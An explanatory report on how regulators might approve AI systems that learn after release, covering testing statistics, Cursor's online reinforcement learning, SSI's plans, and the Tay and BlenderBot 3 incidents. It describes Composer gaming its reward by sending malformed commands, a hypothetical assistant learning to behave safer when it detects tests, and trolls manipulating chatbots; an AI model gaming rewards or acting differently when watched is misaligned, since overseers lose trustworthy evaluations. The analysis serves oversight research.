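# Regulatory approval for AI systems that learn after release into the real world

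## What learning after release means, and why approval assumes a fixed product

An artificial intelligence (AI) system built by machine learning gets its behaviour from its weights, the numerical settings that a developer adjusts during training. The developer usually stops adjusting them before release, so customers use the same model that testers examined until the developer replaces it with a new version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) sums up this sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy.

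A system that learns after release does not fit that sequence, because its behaviour keeps changing while people use it. Developers want this learning so that systems can stay current and respond to corrections. Without it, a coding assistant trained in January has no information about software libraries released in March, and it can repeat a mistake however often a user corrects it. Approving such systems is now a practical question for regulators because one company plans a general-purpose system, one with no single intended use, that would keep learning after release. Regulators mostly approve things they can examine once and then recognise again. Whether they could approve this system depends first on what changes after release, and people use "learning" for several different things.

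### Four ways a released system can change

*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), by Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, gives the example of a developer who tells a coding assistant to handle file paths with Python's pathlib module instead of the older os.path. If the assistant is a frozen model, one whose weights do not change while people use it, the correction lasts only as long as the conversation. When the developer opens a new conversation the next morning, the assistant uses os.path again.

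Many products now give the frozen model an external memory, which leaves its weights unchanged. Software around the model stores a note such as "this team uses pathlib" and adds it to the model's input next time, or fetches a relevant document when a topic comes up. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT keeps details about its users and that Anthropic's Claude Code takes notes on users' preferences and feedback.

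Notes alone can change a system's behavior considerably. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave a frozen model 97 simulated bank-customer tasks, four times each, with a memory that started empty. When the system was told after each conversation only whether it had succeeded, its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of the same model searching the bank's policy documents. When it also received the correct steps after a failure, its success rate rose to 2.6 times that baseline. The tasks repeated and the feedback was always correct, so a real help desk should expect smaller gains. Still, a regulator who checked only that the weights were unchanged would have missed the improvement entirely. *Context Scaling* (2026) warns that even after a model has passed its safety tests, stored text can also change when the system refuses a request, or carry a planted error from one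 session to the next.

Notes are easier to govern because someone can find and delete them. For that reason, *RADE* (2026), a proposal for controlling deployed language models, would put new information into memory first and move only stable patterns into the weights, with tests around each weight update.

In periodic retraining, the developer collects data from use, trains a new version away from users, tests it and releases it frozen. If enough people make the pathlib correction, the next version applies it for everybody. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes a code editor, turns users' responses to its Composer model into a training signal and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Each version passes the company's own tests first, so this still counts as periodic retraining, though barely. An outside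 examiner who needed a week per version could be more than thirty versions behind.

In continual learning, a system's weights change in response to what it encounters during use, and nobody examines each new state before people rely on it. (Computer scientists also use the term for learning through notes, but here it means only changes to the weights.) Dennis and colleagues tested a similar process, which turns the day's corrections into training material overnight and adjusts a small model's weights by morning. Across ten simulated programming projects, the adjusted models answered 80.4% of questions about earlier work correctly, compared with 36.8% for models relying on repeatedly shortened summaries, the usual method in coding assistants. That is a strong commercial argument for changing weights. However, the process would leave every user with a different model, and none of its three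 stages is a safety test.

General-purpose models mostly do not learn after release yet. Wilf-Townsend (2025) wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that, as of December 2025, no laboratory had released one that updates itself through everyday use. Six months later, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) still described language models as largely static in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns new tasks tends to lose old ones.

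Forgetting matters to a regulator because a model's safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that at first refuses to write attack software. Some users object that they test security for a living, and many of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it gradually refuses less, even though no one has attacked it. This growing difference between a system's present behaviour and its behaviour when it was tested is called drift.

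The refusal story is a thought experiment, but a milder case occurred in real use with Composer. Cursor at first threw away training examples in which Composer had sent a malformed command to a tool. Composer began sending malformed commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then went unpenalized. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and Cursor's monitoring detected the change. Cursor could correct the reward and train again. With continual learning, the remedy would be rollback to an earlier version, which would also discard anything useful the system had learned since.

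### What each form of permission takes for granted

Governments have a few ways of deciding which products can be sold. The details differ by country and industry, but each way assumes something about the product.

| Form of permission | Who decides, and when | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-market approval | A public body, before anyone may sell or use the product | The product on sale matches the one the body examined |
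| Self-declaration | The maker, who checks the product against published requirements and signs for the result | The maker can describe the product's behaviour and will notice when the description stops being true |
| Outside conformity assessment | An independent body, before sale and again after a large change | Changes come as separate versions, rarely enough to examine |
| Trial permit | A public body, for a limited place, period or group of people | The holder can limit who meets the system and can stop the trial |
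| Suspension or recall | A public body, after release | Someone can tell which units have the fault, and a sound version exists to put in their place |

Trial permits suit a changing system best, because safety depends more on the limits around the trial than on a finished description of the product. They are also the furthest from what a company wants, which is to sell to everyone. Suspension and recall also allow for change, but they come after the harm and are hard to apply when each customer's copy has learned different things.

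A benchmark report, a safety review and an outside sign-off all refer to one exact set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a technical paper on updating released models, names loss of certification, ahead of computing time, as the main drawback of continual learning in use. A related weakness affects some laws, which choose the models to regulate by the amount of computing used in training. Wilf-Townsend points out that this number becomes a poorer guide if a model can gain abilities afterwards.

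Regulators have ways of handling products that change. A common arrangement sets requirements before release, adds monitoring afterwards, and demands a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change large enough that the original assessment may no longer hold. *Update Opacity* (2026) recommends this as a general template for AI. For medical devices, US rules also let a manufacturer agree some later changes with the regulator in advance, which *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) treats as the main answer to approvals designed for a "frozen artifact". Both arrangements require someone to decide where one version ends and the next begins. A system that learns continually may make thousands of small updates, none substantial on its own, that together change it a great deal.

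*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a licence that an authority could review throughout a system's life and suspend after a serious incident or once the system had moved outside its approved scope. This suits a changing product better, but the authority would still have to define the scope of a system marketed on its ability to learn any job, and to monitor its behaviour day by day.

### Why a test result expires

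Finding out how a system behaves takes trials, and the number of trials sets a hard limit on what anyone can claim.

Suppose that on a fraction *p* of tasks, the coding assistant deletes files its user wanted to keep. The chance that *n* independent trials all finish without such a deletion is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that would still give a clean run a one-in-twenty chance, an assessor sets (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and gets *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this exact limit for small medical trials. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is very close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. Drug-safety specialists use it when a side effect has not appeared in any patient, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

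Three hundred trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or roughly 47,000 if one of them fails.

Now suppose the assistant's weights change every night and the testers can run 5,000 trials a day. The lowest failure rate they can demonstrate for any day's version is three divided by 5,000, or 6 in 10,000, however many months they keep testing. Six days would give them 30,000 clean trials, but those trials would be split among six different versions of the assistant.

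The difference between failure rates of 1 and 6 in 10,000 is large when a system is heavily used. Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain. At that volume, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 40,000 failures a day, and 6 in 10,000 means 240,000.

Engineers who assess self-driving cars faced this problem before language models drew attention to it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that test miles support a reliability claim only if the car drove them with the same version of its software, and that frequent updates may make the necessary testing "simply infeasible".

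Daily testing is still useful for catching frequent harm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, defends modest test suites because 299 clean prompts are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100 at the usual confidence level. A short run every morning would therefore catch an assistant that had started to do something bad often. It would be much less informative about rare failures. Kaur calculates that 520 clean prompts reduce the odds that a model does harm once in 1,000 prompts, rather than once in 2,000, by less than a quarter. A regulator can therefore see clean results every day and learn very little about a failure that is rare but catastrophic.

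Even these figures are too optimistic, because the rule of three rests on two assumptions. One is that the trials are independent. But a thousand rewordings of the same request may well succeed or fail together, and would then provide far less information than a thousand separate tasks. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, worked through the case of a nuclear plant's protection system and concluded that assuming independence can make a reliability assessment "extremely optimistic".

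The other assumption is that test inputs resemble the inputs the system will meet in use, in roughly the same proportions. A developer can arrange that for a machine that sorts parcels of known sizes in one warehouse. An open environment is a setting whose people, inputs and events the developer cannot list or control in advance, so testers have no complete list from which to draw trials. Users find new purposes for the assistant, and some try to break it by looking for inputs the testers missed. The mix of requests also changes, so a sample that was representative in spring may not be by autumn. Simple failure-rate calculations suit an unchanging vehicle under statistically unchanging conditions, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). A continual learner in an open environment meets neither condition. More trials of the same kind would also not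 reveal whether a system had come to behave more cautiously whenever a prompt looks like a test, a possibility that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative raises.

### When earlier trials still count

Discarding every old result after every update would be too strict. If an update changed only a comment in the program code, yesterday's 30,000 trials count as much as they did before. But it is hard to know that an update had only small effects, and counting the weights it changed doesn't measure this.

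Suppose a developer can guarantee that an update changes the outcome on at most 1 task in 10,000. An assistant shown to fail less than once in 10,000 tasks would then fail less than twice in 10,000 after the update. The old trials still count, but the limit rises with each update, reaching 11 in 10,000 after ten. Something like this reasoning lies behind the "drift bounds" that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists among possible remedies, under which a system that has moved too far from its tested state must be evaluated again. The developer must also establish the guarantee. Doing so by trial takes about 30,000 comparisons of the old version with the new, so the developer saves little unless a computer can make the comparisons at low cost or the system's design isolates the part that learns.

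A developer might offer a weaker assurance, that the new version is very probably no worse than the old. Regulators already accept similar arguments. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, cite the US route for medical devices "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law, which requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as before. Their mathematics shows that such an assurance supports only a weak claim by itself. Suppose the old system fails once in 10,000 demands, and the assessor is 99% sure that the new one is no worse. Nothing limits how bad the new system might be if the remaining 1% chance comes true, so the cautious estimate of its failure rate, before any new trials, is about 1 in 100, a hundred times the old rate. A system that updates nightly would raise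 new doubt with each update.

New trials can lower that estimate, and old ones can then help a little. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven safely through winter and must now drive in summer. If we are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 clean winter trials can replace about 120 summer ones, and adding more winter trials helps less and less. This is the easier problem, since only the conditions change and the car's software stays fixed. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

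Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, suggests labelling each piece of evidence with the exact configuration it came from, the parts it depends on and its expiry date, so that replacing one part would invalidate only the results that relied on it. Srivastava notes that nobody has yet tested the scheme in practice. It would work best for a system made of separable parts, such as a model, a store of notes and a set of permissions. When a system learns by changing its weights, one update can affect every behaviour, and the developer may be unable to tell which results are no longer valid.

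## A general-purpose system meant to learn on the job

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has a plan for such a system. Ilya Sutskever founded the company with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI, where he had been chief scientist. SSI intends to make only one product, a superintelligence, which is an AI system far more capable than people. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever described how such a system might be released.

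### A student sent out to work

Sutskever thinks the target for advanced AI should be a system that learns jobs after its release, rather than the usual picture of a machine that can do every job on the day it is released. People start with a foundation of skills, lack most of the knowledge that a given job needs, and pick it up by working. His system would likewise start as a "superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", who knows little and goes off to be a programmer or a doctor. Its release would therefore include a period of trial and error. Sutskever agreed with Patel's summary of the system as a mind that can learn every job and that joins an organisation much as a new employee does.

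No existing model could do this, and Sutskever told Patel that nobody yet knows how to build one that could. His main complaint is that current models generalise far worse than people. He compares them to a student of competitive programming who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for only 100 hours, also does very well, and will probably have the better career. The plan needs a model that learns like the second student. Such a model should make fewer mistakes while learning, which would reduce the harm done during trial and error, but it would also change faster after any inspection.

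Patel then raised the possibility that thousands of copies could work in different jobs and the company could merge what they had learned into a single model, which cannot be done with people. He suggested that this model would soon be able to do every job in the economy. Sutskever replied by talking about economic growth and neither adopted nor rejected the idea, so merging is Patel's extrapolation, not a published SSI design. A regulator would still need to know whether SSI would merge the copies. If they stay separate, each hospital has a different system with its own faults. If SSI merges them, there is one system to examine, but a bad lesson from one clinic can reach every clinic with the next merger, much faster than a trainee doctor's bad habits spread.

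Sutskever expects strong economic pressure to put fast learners to work "unless there will be some kind of a regulation that stops it", which he said is possible. He also expects countries to adopt different rules, and those with friendlier rules to grow faster. He gave no figures and said the pace is hard to predict, since much of the world moves at its own speed whatever AI can do. He also doesn't consider how a serious accident would harm a permissive country. Still, a regulator who refused permission would certainly hear the argument that friendlier rules bring faster growth.

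SSI began with a "straight shot" strategy of building superintelligence without selling weaker products along the way. By the time of the interview, Sutskever had come to give more weight to releasing AI in steps and ahead of time, because people find powerful AI very hard to imagine until they see it. He said that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, but he was noncommittal about whether this would change SSI's plans.

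Another reason Patel gave for going gradually is that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. That is a good argument for early and limited release. It is a weaker one for learning in use, because in both examples engineers worked out what had gone wrong and corrected it, whereas a system that learns in use changes itself.

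### What SSI has released

SSI had released no model, product or research paper by 25 November 2026, according to *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), a timeline and forecast by the firm FutureSearch. The company had raised about $8 billion and employed roughly 50 people, according to the same source.

SSI's most substantial public news of the year was a deal with the chip maker Nvidia, announced in a joint statement on 27 July (NVIDIA, 2026). The deal included an investment in the company and access to new hardware that would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. Nvidia invested after seeing some of SSI's closely guarded research, which Sutskever described as "worthy of scaling up". The statement does not describe that research or mention learning after release. The idea of deploying a system that learns on the job rests on what Sutskever told Patel eight months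 earlier.

A month after the deal, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), an article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reported that the investor Gavin Baker expected SSI's first model within days. It also cited unnamed experts who believed that the model updated its weights in real time as it read a document, and that SSI had overcome the loss of safety restraint seen in earlier attempts. No launch followed, and nobody has confirmed the technical claims. FutureSearch now estimates a 3% chance that SSI will publish anything before the end of 2026, and a 40% chance that it will still have published nothing by the end of 2028.

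Regulators therefore have no SSI system to examine, but they can look at a much narrower product that already learns from its users.

### Coding tools that already learn from their users

Cursor, the code-editor company, updates two models from users' behaviour. The simpler one, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts or ignores. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain with a simplified example how that choice becomes an update. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If a suggestion has a chance *p* of acceptance, showing it earns on average

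0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so a suggestion is worth showing only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor collects a batch of these scores and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This is reinforcement learning, the "RL" of the title. The scoring that Cursor really uses also takes account of a suggestion's size and of the further suggestions it could lead to.

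The new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all the improvement comes from leaving out unwanted ones.

The formula behind each update is valid only for suggestions made by the version that Cursor is updating. Once the weights change, the formula no longer applies to the old data, so Cursor has to release the new version to collect more. Each cycle takes between an hour and a half and two hours. A regulator who insisted on examining each version for a week would slow this down and also force Cursor to learn from stale data or in far fewer, larger steps.

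Composer, the second model, carries out whole coding requests. Every five hours, an update adjusts all the model's weights using billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from users' sessions with the current version. Jackson and colleagues warn that learning from older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps, so for Composer too, a long wait for approval could make learning less reliable.

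Cursor measured the gains for Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These improvements are modest, and the company reported them without sample sizes or margins of error. None of the three measures concerns safety. The figures are also for an older model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the later model's progress to larger-scale training, more complex training environments and new learning methods, so user feedback is probably one source of improvement among several.

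Cursor's own tests are the only check before release that either account describes. Neither mentions a regulator.

Composer is still far from Sutskever's trainee doctor, partly because programmers usually react to its proposed edits within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as the model takes on longer tasks, but also clearer, since the user will be judging a finished piece of work. A doctor may wait months to find out whether a treatment worked, and may never find out whether another would have worked better. Sutskever told Patel that AI systems could learn from long tasks more efficiently with a value function, which estimates partway through a task how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows at once that something went wrong. A medical learner trained this way would change partly in response to its own estimates of patients' progress,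 so someone would have to check those estimates too.

### How everyday feedback could wear down safety

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines three ways a coding assistant could become less safe within six months without anyone attacking it. In one, its refusals gradually weaken. In another, it gets better at exploiting software weaknesses as security researchers discuss them with it for legitimate reasons. In the third, it learns to recognize signs of a safety test, such as formal wording and methodical probing, and behaves more cautiously when they appear. The three together would be worse than any one alone, because an assistant that knows more about exploiting software and refuses less might still pass its safety tests.

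This argument is based on how training works, without supporting experiments. Goemans and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also warn of "accidental unlearning of safety training" but don't test for it.

Composer offers some evidence from real use that feedback from well-meaning users can push a model somewhere its developer didn't want it to go. Its habits of sending malformed commands and of asking questions to avoid risky edits both came from ordinary user sessions, and Cursor intended neither. The second would have made the model much less useful if it had continued, because nothing in the scoring would have pushed it back toward editing. But neither habit was a loss of safety training, and the second made the model more cautious. Both also came from mistakes in the scoring, whereas in the Oxford story about refusals, the scoring works as the developer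 intended and the users really are happier.

Jackson and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from the same episodes. When a model cheats in a simulation, it gets a higher score and nothing outside the simulation exposes it, but real users notice the cheating because they are trying to get work done. Each trick a model finds therefore serves as a bug report, and if the score captures what users want, a higher score means a better model.

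User feedback can reveal bad code because the person who suffers from it also gives the feedback. But a criminal who receives working attack code is a satisfied user, and the victim doesn't send Cursor a rating. User feedback therefore contains very little information about harm to other people, which most refusals are meant to prevent.

Sutskever's remarks to Patel suggest a different reason for optimism. He wonders whether several difficulties in giving an AI system human values, including the fragility of what it learns about them, are cases of poor generalisation. If so, a system that generalised as well as people do might keep its values while learning a new job, as most new employees do. He called the question unanswerable for now. The possibility is serious, but a regulator could hardly rely on it before SSI has a system to test.

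Wilf-Townsend adds that learning in use might resemble a better memory and have little effect on safety. The effect probably depends on how much each update can change the system, and the proposed remedies try to control that.

### Testing the proposed remedies

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists four possible remedies and says none is fully developed. Each can be checked against Composer's known problems and the imaginary assistant.

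Drift limits, which would trigger a new evaluation once a system had changed too much, depend on measuring the right thing. A limit on the rate of editing would have caught Composer's excessive questions but not its malformed commands, unless someone had thought to count those too. A limit on overall change would make no sense for Sutskever's learner, which has to change a great deal to become a doctor. Its limits would have to apply to chosen behaviours, such as refusing to write attack software, and leave it free to learn medicine.

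Checking whether a system still refuses harmful requests after an update looks feasible. Suppose a model refuses 99% of them at release. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, an assessor needs to test each version on about 2,300 harmful requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 98%. A computer can run that many in a day. But the assessor must compare each new version with the original rather than the previous one. If every update lowered the refusal rate by 0.05 percentage points, the difference between successive versions would be too small for this test to detect. With an update every five hours, the rate would fall below 92% within a month.

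The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a system that learns from everything it encounters will also learn from its tests, and may get better at passing them without becoming safer. Assessors can avoid this by testing a copy with learning switched off. That would not help if ordinary users who write like testers had already taught the system to be careful with that sort of request.

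**Update logs** would record what a system learned from use. A log of Composer's training data would be far too long for anyone to read, at billions of tokens per update. Reading it might not help much anyway. In the story about refusals, each entry would show an honest security professional getting help with legitimate work, and the harm would come from the combined effect of many such interactions.

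Logs become much more useful if the developer also keeps every version of the weights. One update every five hours makes 144 versions in a 30-day month. If a fault appeared and stayed, an investigator could test the middle version, discard the half that cannot contain the change, and repeat. Eight tests would be enough to find the first faulty version, and the log would then show what went into that update. This method would work well for a sudden fault like the malformed commands, but poorly for slow erosion, where no one update is to blame. Because it helps after the harm, it is more useful for investigating accidents than as a condition for approval.

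**Separating stable from changing parts** would keep safety behaviour in fixed components and confine learning to the rest. If this worked, testers could examine the fixed components once and rely on the result. But in today's models, safety behaviour depends on the same weights as everything else, and Cursor's method adjusts all of Composer's weights at each update.

A developer could put the stable part outside the model, as a frozen filter that checks each request and answer. GitHub's Copilot is a small precedent. It used a separate model with 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, to decide whether to show a suggestion. Cursor considered this design for Tab but changed the main model instead, to use the main model's much richer representation of the code. A frozen safety filter would also be less capable than the model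 it checks, and the gap would grow as the model learned. After a year of learning chemistry on the job, the system might give a dangerous answer that the filter could not recognise. The filter would still be useful against harms that testers can already describe.

Under **continuous certification**, regulators would permanently monitor the system's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once. *AI Deployment Authorisation* describes a detailed but untested version. An authority would score a system from 0 to 100 on each of five criteria: risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and ease of auditing. It would grant a time-limited certificate only if all five scores reached a set threshold. Where lives are at stake, the bottom of each score's confidence interval would have to reach the threshold, to allow for statistical uncertainty.

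That last rule is sensible, but it might force the authority to refuse a safe system that learns quickly, because no version lasted long enough to be proven safe. SSI could ease the problem by letting its system learn for a month and then freezing it for a week of tests. The certificate would then mean much more, but this schedule would be close to periodic retraining.

Withdrawing a certificate also gets harder as people come to rely on the system. Programmers can work without code suggestions for an afternoon, but a hospital where the system had taken over a doctor's work would need a replacement the same day. The authority would therefore have to require in advance either a tested earlier version or staff who could take over.

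The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative puts more hope in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. If researchers could identify, say, the 50 internal features that make a model refuse dangerous requests, they could check them after every update, which should take less work than sampling thousands of conversations. They might even see a safeguard weakening before the model's behaviour changed. The Initiative compares this to checking that a car's brakes are still connected while its engine rebuilds itself. But current methods describe a model that isn't changing, and researchers have no mature way to track such features as a model keeps learning. Even a good method could give false reassurance, since the features might remain while the model learned to bypass them.

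Of these ideas, a limit on how many of the original version's refusals the system can lose seems the closest to practical use. It needs no new science, but it covers only the harms that someone has written tests for, and it works only if an assessor can get access to the model.

### Whom to regulate when users change the model

That assumption may fail if each user's copy learns separately. Wilf-Townsend considers such a future, with at least as many models as users, and finds that three common approaches to regulation would all weaken.

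The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 include thresholds based on training compute. These thresholds would classify two copies of the same model the same way, even if one had since spent a year learning from work in a weapons laboratory.

Learning after release can also make a pre-release audit outdated. An auditor might find that a model gives little help with biological weapons, but the model could gradually pick up the missing knowledge while doing ordinary research for a drug company or university laboratory, without anyone intending it. Users could permanently weaken the developer's safeguards, by accident or on purpose.

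The third approach is to regulate the company instead of the model, by setting rules for how a developer manages risk. Its supporters favour it partly because rules for particular models quickly go out of date. Wilf-Townsend objects that such rules govern what a company does during development, while important changes would now come later, from users. At present, the people who understand a model best also control what it becomes. If users' everyday work reshapes the model, control passes to people who cannot run safety tests and may not know that anything has changed. An insurance agent, for example, may not know that a tool has slowly learned to discriminate.

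Goemans and colleagues are more favourable to company-level rules and recommend them as a complement to rules for models, alongside monitoring after release, because systems increasingly gain abilities outside the original training. The two positions are closer than they look, and much of the difference depends on who carries out the updates. Cursor collects feedback from all its users, makes every change itself and sends everyone the same result. A law aimed at the company could require it to test refusals before each release and to keep the old versions. The same would be true of SSI if it used its own computers to merge what its copies learned. Wilf-Townsend's objection is strongest when copies learn separately, especially on users' own machines, where the developer may not see the changes at all.

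Wilf-Townsend sees two options for regulators. They could monitor individual copies of a model after release, which would be expensive and would expose what people do with them. Or they could regulate how developers allow their models to change, permitting some kinds of learning and forbidding others. Nobody knows yet whether developers can separate the kinds of learning that cleanly. The second option still looks more promising because it places the duty on the only party able to test the result. For SSI, it might mean a rule that no copy may learn from a patient or client unless the company can inspect and undo what it learned.

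## Chatbots that learned from the public without prior approval

No public body had to approve Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, Meta's BlenderBot 3 in 2022 or an April 2025 update to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Each company wanted to learn from the public and decided for itself when its system was ready. Tay and BlenderBot 3 ran on models far weaker than today's, but any system that learns from the public will be exposed to the same kinds of users.

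### Tay's sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and gave it the personality of a 19-year-old American. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers had trained it on anonymised public data and material from professional comedians, and expected it to pick up more language from its conversations.

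A few hours after the launch, a post on the message board 4chan linked to Tay's account and encouraged people to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages. Tay soon began tweeting abuse. Microsoft took it offline shortly after midnight, about 16 hours after launch. By then it had over 50,000 followers and had sent more than 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016).

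People still disagree about how much of this was learning. Tay had a game in which it repeated whatever a user told it to. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who tried to draw Tay into an antisemitic remark. When Tay declined to comment, the user got the remark through the repeating game. That exchange required no learning, so the trick would presumably have worked as soon as Tay was released.

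Some of Tay's offensive tweets were not repetitions. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum treats this as language Tay had absorbed from trolls, but it could also have come from the original training data. A report from The Verge, carried by Zeus News (2016), found that within 15 hours Tay had both called feminism a "cancer" and declared its love for it. Tay seems to have picked up phrases from different people rather than learned a lasting view.

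Later commentators disagreed on the same point. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, a blog post, argues that the repeating game was a scripted rule left over from an open-source chatbot library, and that better quality checks would have removed it. PromptRiskDB, a database of attacks on AI systems, records that users exploited the game to skew the data Tay learned from. Both could be right if Tay's repetitions went back into its training data. An investigator could settle the matter by asking copies of Tay saved in its first and fifteenth hours the same innocent questions. Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* said at the time that it was unclear how much Tay had learned, and without such copies that is still the safest conclusion.

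Microsoft apologised on 25 March. It said a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability in Tay, and it accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing this. The company had filtered Tay's language, run user studies and stress-tested the system. It also had some reason for confidence, because its similar chatbot in China, Xiaoice, had reportedly held more than 40 million conversations without a major incident. But Xiaoice's success in one open environment turned out to be a poor guide to how Tay would fare in another.

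Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, accept that Microsoft may not have anticipated this particular attack. But they argue that software which learns from the public always has weaknesses of this kind, so its developer should expect surprises and prepare for them. They say Microsoft staff should have monitored Tay closely enough to keep the abuse from reaching the public. Tay sent about 100 tweets a minute. If each took ten seconds to review, Microsoft would have needed about 17 reviewers working at any moment. A company of its size could have afforded that for a day, but nobody could review a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users this way.

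Microsoft could have held back its chatbot Tay, and Twitter could have suspended the account. Microsoft withdrew Tay after less than a day of public abuse. A week later, the company accidentally put it back online during testing. Tay repeatedly posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" to itself, several times a second, where more than 200,000 followers could see it, until Microsoft took it down again. Its successor, Zo, avoided the original problem by refusing to discuss subjects such as politics and religion.

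### BlenderBot 3 and its trolls

Meta had planned for hostile users when it opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on a public website in August 2022. Users could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down beside each of the chatbot's messages. Anyone who clicked thumbs-down could choose a reason, such as "Rude / Inappropriate", and might then get a chance to explain what the chatbot should have done better. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) call this continual learning, but they specify that Meta would train in large batches and that the model "is not updated online". With this periodic retraining, a malicious user could not change the model during a conversation.

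The researchers still had to keep bad feedback out of the next batch of training data. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) divided users into "helpers", who give honest feedback, and "trolls", who don't. They tested ways to tell the two groups apart on a simple task, in which a small model learned from simulated users' labels to judge whether a message is safe or unsafe.

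The filters first split the labelled messages into groups. A model trained on all but one group predicts the labels in the remaining group, and the process repeats until every message has a prediction. A label is suspect if it disagrees with its prediction. One filter drops each suspect label, another drops everything from any user who has too many of them, and a third does both. Dropping users rests on the assumption that trolls misbehave repeatedly.

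When all the users were helpers, the trained model made errors 4% of the time. The researchers then made half the users trolls. Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time, while "gaslight" trolls wrote only subtle abuse, without obvious swear words, and labelled all of it safe.

| How the researchers filtered the labels | Error rate with ordinary trolls | Error rate with gaslight trolls |
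|---|---|---|
| No filter | 31% | 21% |
| Drop suspect labels | 19% | 31% |
| Drop suspect users | 23% | 38% |
| Drop both | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 8% | 5% |

Filtering worked well against ordinary trolls and backfired against gaslight trolls. Ju and colleagues suggest that the filters failed partly because the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of subtle abuse. A filter trained only on examples that label such abuse as safe has little basis for rejecting a troll's false label. This matters for a system meant to learn new jobs, because its developer will often have no trusted examples of the new work to check users' lessons against.

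The experiment was small, with about 200 messages in each training set. On 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3, a method that used each user's whole record again identified trolls better than one that judged each message separately. But the researchers did not study repeated rounds of learning, in which errors might build up or correct themselves.

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) covers Meta's first months of data. It counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. By that rather arbitrary standard, 26% of 227,637 conversations were adversarial. Honest users were also unreliable teachers. When users marked a reply as inappropriate, paid reviewers judged it to be good 46% of the time.

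User complaints also missed most of the inappropriate messages. Reviewers judged 1.1% of a sample of BlenderBot 3's messages inappropriate. If the sample was representative, the chatbot sent about 30,000 such messages between August and mid-November 2022. Users flagged 2,272 messages as inappropriate, which is fewer than 8% of that total even if every flag was right. A regulator that relied on user complaints to monitor a learning system would see a small and distorted sample of its failures.

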